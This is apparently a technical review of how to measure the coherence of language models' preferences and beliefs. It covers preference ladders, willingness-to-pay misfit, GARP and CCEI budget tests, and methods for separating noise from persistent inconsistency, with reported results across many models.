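Taken literally, the objection fails against Mazeika and colleagues. Each of their outcomes appeared in about 36 comparisons, and utilities fitted to random choices predicted new pairs no better than chance. However, the new pairs used the same 500 outcomes. The fit gives each outcome its own number and doesn't require the numbers for related outcomes to make sense together. A model that always preferred whichever description came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function could predict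 every choice.

Ajayi and colleagues therefore tested whether preferences extend sensibly to improved or worsened versions of an outcome. They took outcomes from the earlier study that had a property they could vary by degrees, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation by the researchers' laboratory, MINT, the middle step is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

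Another model, GPT-5.5, checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100. For each of these, GPT-5.5 chose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order. The researchers also dropped ladders when strong evidence showed that most steps changed something besides the intended property. This check was lenient, since inconclusive results did not count against a ladder. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it on every step, and 115 gave inconclusive results.

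The main test compared every step of the 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order. As the steps improve, the model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of trials in which it chose each step, the norm is

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Each model produced 3,000 of these seven-point curves. Its strict monotonicity score is the share that never fall.

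If a model becomes less likely to choose human happiness over the alligator from one step of the ladder to the next, its preferences may form a cycle. For example, it might choose step 3 over saving the alligator, saving the alligator over step 4, and step 4 over step 3. No ranking fits all three preferences. MINT plots this kind of comparison for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which became less likely to choose human happiness over the alligator from step 3 to step 4 and from step 6 to step 7.

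Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves never fell. Yet the 15 configurations that also compared the steps directly chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically significant rising trend, even if they dipped along the way:

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
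|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
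| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

The researchers also fitted each curve with the closest curve that only rises or only falls. On average, the fit explained about 93% of the variation between steps (an R-squared of 0.93). For GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chatbot training, R-squared was 0.96 even though only 10.1% of its curves never fell.

### Which reversals are errors

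Strict monotonicity makes the models look inconsistent, while R-squared makes them look almost perfectly orderly. Three invented curves show why neither number counts meaningful errors:

| Share of trials won at steps 1 to 7 | Never falls | R-squared | Contains a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 55%, 75%, 90% | No | 0.998 | No |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%, 100% | No | 0.71 | Yes |
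| 0% at every step | Yes | Undefined | No |

The first curve dips from 60% to 55%, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the fixed statement. In the second curve, the model always prefers step 4 to the fixed statement and the fixed statement to step 5. If it also prefers step 5 to step 4 directly, its preferences form a cycle. Strict monotonicity penalizes both dips equally. R-squared distinguishes them, but it gives the second curve a fairly good score, and it would give a perfect score to a curve that fell at every step.

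A dip that stays above 50% can fit a random utility model exactly. Suppose the fixed statement has a mean utility of 0, step 4 has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Step 5 has a higher mean of 1.2, but its utility is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 2. The AI model then prefers step 5 in 54% of comparisons with step 4, but it chooses step 4 over the fixed statement 92% of the time and step 5 over the fixed statement only 72% of the time. These choices are perfectly coherent by the standard of Mazeika and colleagues, but they fail strict monotonicity.

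Small dips can also arise by chance. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring steps were 50% and 55%, the step with the higher rate would record fewer wins about a third of the time, given 20 independent trials at each step. But Ajayi and colleagues ran the trials at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. Ten repeats in one order may therefore provide little more information than one. This makes a dip more likely to reflect a changed answer than a stray trial, but each step has closer to two independent observations than 20. The test for a rising trend treats all the trials as independent, so it probably finds significant trends too easily.

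The scoring method may explain most of the gap between GLM-4.5 Base and the other models. A significant rising trend appeared in 87.4% of its curves, so most did not run in the wrong direction, contrary to what Ajayi and colleagues suggest. The researchers scored this model by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers rather than by the answers it gave. Such probabilities rarely tie exactly, so even a tiny dip makes a curve fail. If seven different values came in random order, only one curve in 5,040 would never fall. The other models often gave the same answer at neighbouring steps, and strict monotonicity allows ties.

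Flat curves also pass, because ties don't count as violations. A model that always chose the fixed statement would score 100%. That choice can be reasonable, since no amount of happiness for ten minutes need outweigh a life, but the score wouldn't show whether the model responds to improvements. A flat curve near 50% might also mean that the model finds the options incomparable. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict monotonicity score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant rising trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

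A more informative score would use only the curves where the model's choice changes somewhere on the ladder, and count those where a lower step beats the fixed statement and a higher step loses to it. Ajayi and colleagues define a related measure, the share of curves that significantly cross 50% more than once, but don't report it in their results tables.

### Effects of reasoning, scale and topic

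Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models tested both ways, with the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 family. It also reduced the share of curves with a rising trend in all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves can't fully explain the gain for GPT-5.4 Nano. Without reasoning, at most 25.3% of its curves could have both risen significantly and never fallen. With reasoning, 58.2% never fell and 76.8% rose significantly, so at least 35.0% did both. The same calculation doesn't show whether flatter curves fully explain the gains for the two larger GPT-5.4 models.

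Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the full-size GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Ministral 3B and Llama-3.1 8B scored about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This doesn't refute the trend Mazeika and colleagues found across a much wider range of abilities, starting with models of half a billion parameters. Size comparisons within the GPT-5.4 family are also hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that such training makes preferences more coherent.

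Scores also differed by topic. Without reasoning, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The researchers argue that random imprecision would have affected all topics equally, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, a model may contain several rankings, with different comparisons eliciting different ones. But only four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few badly written steps could have produced the differences.

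### Measuring the misfit in money

Preferences about prices can be scored in a more practical unit. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate what a user would pay. They were therefore testing a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, whereas the ladder experiment tested the model's own.

The researchers used two kinds of question. One is about the most a user would pay for an item. The other gives two items with prices and is about how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind are $180 for flight X, which costs $150, and $260 for flight Y, which costs $200. By these answers, X leaves the user $30 better off and Y $60 better off, so Y could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent. If the model's direct answer is only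 $10 more, the two results differ by $20, or 11% of the average price.

To score many answers together, the researchers give each item whatever dollar value fits best and measure the remaining error:

misfit = the smallest possible value of √(average of (stated amount − amount implied by the values)²)

In the example, the best values are $186.67 for X and $253.33 for Y. These miss each of the three answers by $6.67, so the misfit is $6.67. The method assumes that a user's gain from a purchase is the item's value minus its price, but assumes nothing about which features the user cares about.

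Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. Every question came with one of nine descriptions of a user's priorities, three for each kind of purchase. The table gives the average misfit in dollars and as a share of typical prices:

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
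| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

The repeated answers let the researchers check how much misfit random variation alone would produce. Five models showed significantly more misfit than this on all nine user descriptions. Qwen did so on only four, despite its large errors on hotels. Its answers probably varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

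The hotel results look worst partly because of the test's design. For each user description, the fit used only three values, one for each type of room, to account for 23 hotel answers. For flights, it used 19 values to account for 38 answers, so it could match inconsistent answers more closely.

A misfit in dollars matters most when it changes which offer a system would recommend. Ford and colleagues compared answers to the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of pairs, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six pairs. The experiment doesn't show which answer was closer to what a real user would want, or whether people would be more consistent.

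Errors also accumulated when the researchers split one change into smaller steps. On four ladders that varied an apartment's floor area or a flight's duration, they compared each model's direct answer about the two ends with the sum of its answers about neighbouring steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the direct answer and the sum differed by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. For Claude Opus 4.8, the differences were 6% and 17%.

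## Scoring choices made under a budget

A model that compares two options at a time reveals one preference per question. If it spends a budget instead, a single answer reveals many preferences, because the model has passed over every other bundle of goods it could have afforded. Economists call this revealed preference and have a complete test of whether such choices are consistent with each other.

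### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a model has $100 a week to spend on coffee and tea. Apart from the units, the numbers come from Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*:

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Bags chosen | Cost | Cost of the other week's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $10 | 4 coffee, 8 tea | $100 | $50 |
| 2 | $10 | $5 | 10 coffee, 0 tea | $100 | $80 |

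In week 1, the model could have bought ten bags of coffee for $50, but it chose the mixed bundle. In week 2, it could have bought the mixed bundle for $80, but it chose ten bags of coffee. Its choices therefore reveal a preference for each bundle over the other.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. Let xₜ be the bundle chosen at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·x be the cost of any bundle x at those prices. Choosing xₜ directly reveals a preference for it over xₛ if

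pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

Revealed preference is transitive, so it also extends through a chain of choices. GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ when the model chose xₛ.

Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them, meaning that each chosen bundle has at least as much utility as any other the chooser could afford. The theorem excludes functions that value all bundles equally, since these would explain anything. To apply it, an evaluator looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive value of an extra dollar λₜ for each choice, such that for every pair of choices

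uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

For the coffee and tea choices, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −50λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to a negative number, so no solution exists.

### The CCEI and its rivals

Choices either satisfy GARP or violate it. To measure how badly they violate it, most researchers use the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the 1970s. It multiplies every budget by the same factor e when working out what the chooser could have afforded, so that xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ only if

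pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ

The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, an e of 0.9 leaves a notional budget of $90 each week, which still covers the rejected bundles at $50 and $80. Once e falls below 0.8, the mixed bundle no longer counts as affordable in week 2 and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8.

Other indices give different results for the same two choices:

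- **Money pump index:** A trader who could deal at both weeks' prices would buy each bundle where it is cheap, for $50 and $80, and sell it to the model for $100. The profit is $70 on sales of $200, or 35%.
- **Houtman–Maks index:** This is based on the fewest choices one must discard to make the rest satisfy GARP. Here it is one of the two.
- **Additive waste:** *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) points out that the CCEI depends only on the choice with the largest share of waste, and describes a measure that adds up the waste from all choices. The cheapest repair attributes $20 of waste to week 2 and none to week 1, which is 10% of spending.

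Which errors count as large depends on the index. Suppose two models each make 24 choices with a budget of $100. The first makes the two contradictory choices above and 22 consistent ones. The second makes twelve separate pairs of contradictory choices, but each rejected bundle would have cost $99, only a dollar less than the budget.

| Index | One large contradiction | Twelve small contradictions |
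|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Money pump, per contradiction | 35% | 1% |
| Fewest choices to discard | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Additive waste | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The CCEI depends only on the worst contradiction, and within it on the link that takes the smallest budget reduction to break. The money pump index counts every link. The number of discarded choices measures how widespread the contradictions are but doesn't reflect the amounts of money involved, so it makes the second model look far worse.

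### Objections to the CCEI

Researchers often take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wasted 20% of its income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the chooser could have reached more cheaply, and no utility function fits these choices. If the goal is to end up with the same two bundles, buying both at week 2 prices would save $20 of the $200 (10%), and buying each in the other week would save $70 (35%), so neither saving matches the 20% figure.

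Polisson and Quah defend a more careful interpretation in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). As Echenique explains it, a CCEI of 0.8 means that under at least one utility function, the chooser could never have done better while spending 20% less, but under every utility function, there is at least one choice where it could have done as well for almost 20% less.

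Echenique's other main objection is that a higher CCEI need not mean more stable preferences. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two selves. One self spends 10% of the budget on the first of two goods and 90% on the second, and the other self does the reverse. Alice's second self makes one choice in ten, while Bob's two selves alternate. At the prices Echenique uses, both shoppers have a CCEI of 0.8. The number of choices to discard distinguishes them, at one in ten for Alice and five in ten for Bob.

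In another of his examples, with four goods, moving the two selves' spending further apart raises the CCEI from about 0.42 to 0.50. The measure of distance is debatable here, because the two selves buy almost none of the same goods to begin with. But switching to the money pump index would not help, because it has the same problem in this example.

There is also no natural pass mark. According to Echenique, the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". Echenique recommends reporting several indices together.

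Andrews discusses a more technical flaw in the CCEI, which can miss violations that depend on a tie. If the mixed bundle had cost exactly $100 in week 2, the choices would violate GARP, but the CCEI would still be 1 because even the smallest reduction in the budgets would remove the contradiction. Andrews proves that an evaluator can avoid such ties, with probability one, by drawing prices at random from a continuous range and having the model spend its whole budget. The money pump index detects violations with ties, but it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

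### GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this test to a language model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a set of 25 tasks, each with 100 points to divide between two goods, and the prices changed from task to task. The set had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

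In every domain, GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI of at least 0.997, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 sets of choices satisfied GARP. But its scores fell when the researchers gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. They also fell when the researchers offered 11 options from each budget instead of a free choice.

| Domain | People, original | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, new price wording | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
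|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but not by as much. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording was unfamiliar. However, a model that always split its points equally would score 1, so GPT-3.5 must have departed from that rule irregularly.

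A model can therefore score highly by following a very simple rule, such as splitting its budget equally between two goods. To test for this, Chen and colleagues checked that the model bought less of a good when its relative price rose. An equal split also passes this check perfectly, because half the budget buys less of a good when it costs more. The utility functions they fitted to the original choices are better evidence against an equal split, because they imply that GPT-3.5 moved its spending towards the cheaper good.

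### How often a random chooser would pass

The power of a GARP test is the probability that it detects a violation by someone who isn't maximising any utility function. Researchers usually measure it with simulated choosers who pick bundles at random.

The two-week example has little power to detect random choice. Suppose a random chooser picks any point along each budget line with equal probability. In week 1 it can buy up to 20 bags of coffee, but its bundle is affordable in week 2 only if it contains at most 6⅔ bags, which happens a third of the time. By the same reasoning applied to tea, its week 2 bundle is affordable in week 1 a third of the time. A violation requires both, so the random chooser violates consistency 1/9 of the time and passes the other 89%. Its average CCEI is about 0.98, which matches the human average for risk in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

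More budgets create more opportunities for contradiction, but only if the budget lines cross. If one budget covers everything the other does and more, the two choices can never contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' 25 budgets form 300 pairs, and 99.9% of their simulated random choosers violated GARP, so their test had plenty of power to rule out random choice.

Having only two goods also limits the test, because any cycle of choices then includes two that directly contradict each other. With three or more goods, choices can form a longer cycle even if every pair is compatible. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), 154 people divided money among three assets under 50 budgets, and only 20 satisfied GARP. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) gives an average CCEI of 0.870 for the same data. That is well below the scores of Chen and colleagues' participants, although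 those were different people doing different tasks.

A test that is good at detecting random choice can still miss other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique gives an example with three goods and two shopping trips, with a different self choosing on each trip. At one pair of prices, the two selves' choices have a CCEI of about 0.2. At another pair, the same selves' choices show no violation. Random choosers would do equally well on both tests, because the second test is the first with the goods relabelled.

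### Later tests

Later models have also scored close to the maximum on simple budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports these averages over 100 simulations:

| Model family | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, range across earlier experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

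All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers. But a score of 1.000 leaves no room to measure improvement, so telling newer models apart on this test would require harder budgets.

**Personas.** Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. Its average CCEI was 0.127 as the biotechnology expert and 0.298 as the economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 in two runs with a basic role.

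These results should be treated with caution. Wen gives GPT-3.5's average in the original experiment as 0.873, which doesn't match the figures Chen and colleagues published. The persona scores are also implausibly low. For two contradictory choices to produce a CCEI of 0.127, each rejected bundle must have cost less than 13% of the budget. With two goods, the model would have had to spend nearly everything on whichever good had become several times more expensive. Misread prices or badly recorded answers could explain this as easily as a persona's priorities.

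**Moral choices.** In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) adapted the budget test to five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. A model rated its agreement with each statement from 0 to 5 by choosing one of 100 sets of ratings that all used up the same budget. In some rounds, for example, each point of agreement with one statement used 2 units of a 12-unit budget, and each point of agreement with the others used 1. Other rounds reversed the scale for some statements, so that disagreement used up the budget.

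Seror tested 39 models over 160 such rounds and compared each with 1,000 simulated random choosers who saw the same options. Seven models had a higher CCEI than at least 95% of the random choosers. If all 39 had chosen randomly, about two would have done so by chance, so some models probably had stable preferences. For the other 32, the test couldn't rule out random choice. Some of them had picked "Option 1" throughout, which amounts to random choice because Seror shuffled the options.

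The scores themselves were low, and one of the seven successful models had a CCEI of only 0.333. Seror warns that the scores may understate the models' consistency, since the answer a consistent model would have chosen may not have been among the 100 options. The comparison with random choosers is more informative because the random choosers faced the same restriction.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

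This test used choices from short menus and did not test GARP, but it covers failures that a CCEI can miss. The models had almost perfectly transitive preferences and nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. But moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the model was close to indifferent.

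All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the same instruction could produce different portfolios depending on which company made the model. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. So when a model has coherent preferences, its developer may have chosen them.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple allocation games. Hiding the social context shifted the models' choices towards maximising their own payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that the results of revealed-preference tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

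Researchers can also use GARP to generate training data. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers, and trained it on simulated shoppers whose choices all satisfied GARP. After this training, its errors in predicting the 154 people's choices fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5 to 15 choices, even though most of those people violated GARP.

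### Testing beliefs and preferences together

Choices under uncertainty can satisfy GARP and still make no sense as a combination of beliefs and preferences. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay $1 each if it rains tomorrow, and others that pay $1 each if it stays dry:

| Choice | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets | Dry tickets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
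| 1 | $2 | $1 | 40 | 20 | $100 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | 30 | 70 | $100 |

The prices are in an arbitrary currency unit, so a ticket can cost more than its face value. These choices satisfy GARP. In choice 2, the model could have bought the tickets from choice 1 for $60 but didn't, so it prefers the second bundle. In choice 1, the model couldn't afford the second bundle, which would have cost $130.

However, no single set of beliefs explains both choices if the model maximises expected utility and is not risk-seeking. In choice 1, rain tickets cost twice as much as dry tickets but the model bought more of them, so it must assign rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. In choice 2, the tickets cost the same and the model bought more dry tickets, so it must assign dry weather at least as high a probability as rain.

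Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a general test for such conflicts in 2015. A set of choices passes if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function explain them all, assuming that extra money never becomes more valuable as the payoff grows. The evaluator works as follows:

1. List pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff on the left of each pair.
2. Keep only lists in which each state, such as rain, appears equally often on the left and right, and so does each choice.
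3. For each pair, divide the price of the left-hand ticket by the price of the right-hand one.
4. Multiply these ratios. The choices fail if the product exceeds 1 for any list.

In the example, one list pairs 40 rain tickets with 20 dry tickets from choice 1, and 70 dry tickets with 30 rain tickets from choice 2. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1. Their product is 2, so the choices fail.

The test works because an expected utility maximiser buys each kind of ticket until

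price = probability of the state × value of an extra dollar in that state / value of an extra dollar of budget

Step 2 makes the probabilities and the values of the budget cancel out of the product. Each remaining factor is the value of an extra dollar at the larger payoff divided by its value at the smaller one. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't either.

Andrews adds a graded version, which multiplies the larger payoff in each pair by a factor e and keeps the pair only if the result is still larger than the other payoff. The score E is the largest e, up to 1, at which the choices pass. In the example, E is 0.5, because 40 × 0.5 is no longer larger than 20, and without that pair no failing list remains. The CCEI of the same choices is 1. There are finitely many ratios between payoffs, so a computer can find E by solving a linear program for each ratio it tries.

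E measures the size of a conflict in payoffs, not in prices. If the rain ticket in choice 1 had cost $1.01 instead of $2, the conflict between the implied beliefs could have been tiny, but E would still be 0.5 for the same tickets. An earlier index by Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito measures how much the beliefs or prices would have to change to remove the conflict, so the $1.01 case would score as much less serious. But that index stays the same if the number of tickets changes and the order of the payoffs doesn't. Andrews prefers E for training because it changes smoothly with the model's choices, as long as all payoffs are positive.

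People do badly on joint tests. Dembo and colleagues found that expected utility, with equal probabilities for the three states, couldn't fully explain any participant's 50 choices. They also calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before it could, which extends the CCEI to expected utility. Only 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 on this measure. Under a looser standard, which allows for aversion to unknown probabilities and only requires sensible responses to the known ones, 68.2% did.

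Nobody appears to have applied Echenique and Saito's test, or E, to a language model. Andrews found no such study as of August 2026, and the budget experiments above test only whether some utility function fits the choices. The closest work that Andrews cites is by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities, then gave them decisions that depended on those probabilities, and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. Their method relies on stated probabilities, whereas Echenique and Saito's test would infer a model's beliefs from its choices alone.

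## Separating inconsistency from noise and changes of context

When a model's answers violate a norm, its judgements may not really conflict. Models choose their words partly at random, react to small changes in phrasing, and adapt to the task or role a user gives them. A model may also switch between several viewpoints that are each consistent. Evaluators can separate these causes by repeating the questions and varying one thing at a time:

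| Cause of the violation | Repeat the exact questions | Average over many wordings | Keep context and role the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Varies from run to run | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Wording | Recurs | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Change of context or role | Recurs | Remains | Disappears |
| Several stable viewpoints | Varies, in patterns that one noisy viewpoint can't explain | Remains, and averaging may even create it | Remains |
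| Conflict in judgement | Recurs | Remains | Remains |

Some questions produce more random variation than others. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's repeated estimates vary most for probabilities in the middle of the scale and least near certainty. The frequentist metric for forecasts allows for this pattern.

Averaging removes random errors only if they cancel out. Suppose a model mistakenly gives the probability of the opposite event in one answer out of ten. If its other answers give an event probability p, its average answer is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.8p + 0.1. For an event and its opposite, these averages still sum to 1. For three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, they sum to 1.1, so noise alone produces a violation that averaging does not remove. Li and colleagues mention theories of human judgement in which noise likewise breaks some norms on average but not others.

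### How much variation to expect

The simplest check for noise is to ask the same question twice. Li and colleagues did this with every question they put to Jev. They estimated that a coherent system with the same variation would miss the negation norm by 0.013 on average, while Jev missed it by 0.064. Most of Jev's error was a consistent bias towards "yes". Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the probabilities given to single labels should average 1/3 whichever labels are correct, but Jev's averaged 0.380. Added over three labels, that excess accounts for the 0.141 error in its three-label sums.

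Repeating a prompt exactly can't reveal the effects of wording, which may be much larger than the variation between repeats. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same instruction and 0.52 when they reworded it. Exact repetition can also produce a lot of variation. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one model that judges other models' answers gave different judgments on more than a fifth of identical prompts.

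*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found steadier judgements in five model families, each of which gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten moral dilemmas. But ten dilemmas give only a rough estimate of consistency, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide a large shift in confidence.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that the effects of rewording a question can be mistaken for gender bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant. They therefore recommend comparing any deliberate change with a rewording that keeps the meaning and alters a similar share of the text. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical advice, only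 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

The same lesson applies to consistency norms, because adding "not" to a question changes its wording as well as its meaning. Li and colleagues had no control that changed only the wording, and they cite another audit of Jev in which its negation violations were no larger than the changes that rewording caused. The size of an effect is more informative than its statistical significance. As *JudgeSense* points out, if two prompts produce different distributions of answers, the effect isn't exactly zero, so with enough data even a trivial rewording effect becomes significant.

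### Subtracting noise from a gap in probabilities

Potash used rewording to divide inconsistency into a noisy part and a lasting part. In one test item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model sees how often each source was right in the past and has to infer whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The calculation has seven steps:

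1. Ask how likely the plant is to close. This is the direct answer.
2. In separate conversations, ask how likely the newspaper is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each case.
3. Combine these into a rebuilt answer. The correct figures are a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful, in which case closure is 11.4% likely, and a 74.2% chance that it is careless, in which case closure is 37.4% likely. The rebuilt answer is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.
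4. Subtract the log-odds of the rebuilt answer from the log-odds of the direct answer. A model that got every part right but gave a direct answer of 40% would have a gap of 0.41.
5. Repeat the questions in two other wordings, such as "How likely is it that" instead of "What is the probability that".
6. Calculate the variance of the three gaps for each item, and average it over all items to get σ². The rewording noise is σ.
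7. Average the three gaps for each item and use these averages to calculate the persistent incoherence:

persistent incoherence = √(mean of the squared average gaps − σ²/3)

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistent incoherence is zero. The subtraction is needed because an average over three wordings still has a third of the noise variance. Suppose one model's gaps on an item are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3, and another's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Both average 0.3. If σ² is calculated from this item alone, it is 0.36 for the first model, so noise could easily account for the average and the persistent incoherence is zero. For the second model, σ² is 0.01 and the persistent incoherence is 0.29.

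Potash tested seven models. The mean gap is the average size of the gap over 90 items in one wording, regardless of whether the direct answer was higher or lower. The figures for noise and persistent incoherence come from 83 comparisons in three wordings. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Correlation of gap with error |
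|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

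GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean gap and similar noise, but persistent incoherence is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce its inconsistency. Gemini's gaps scattered around other values, so asking again would leave much of its inconsistency. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

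Persistent incoherence can exceed the mean gap because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly consistent on most items but persistently wrong on a few.

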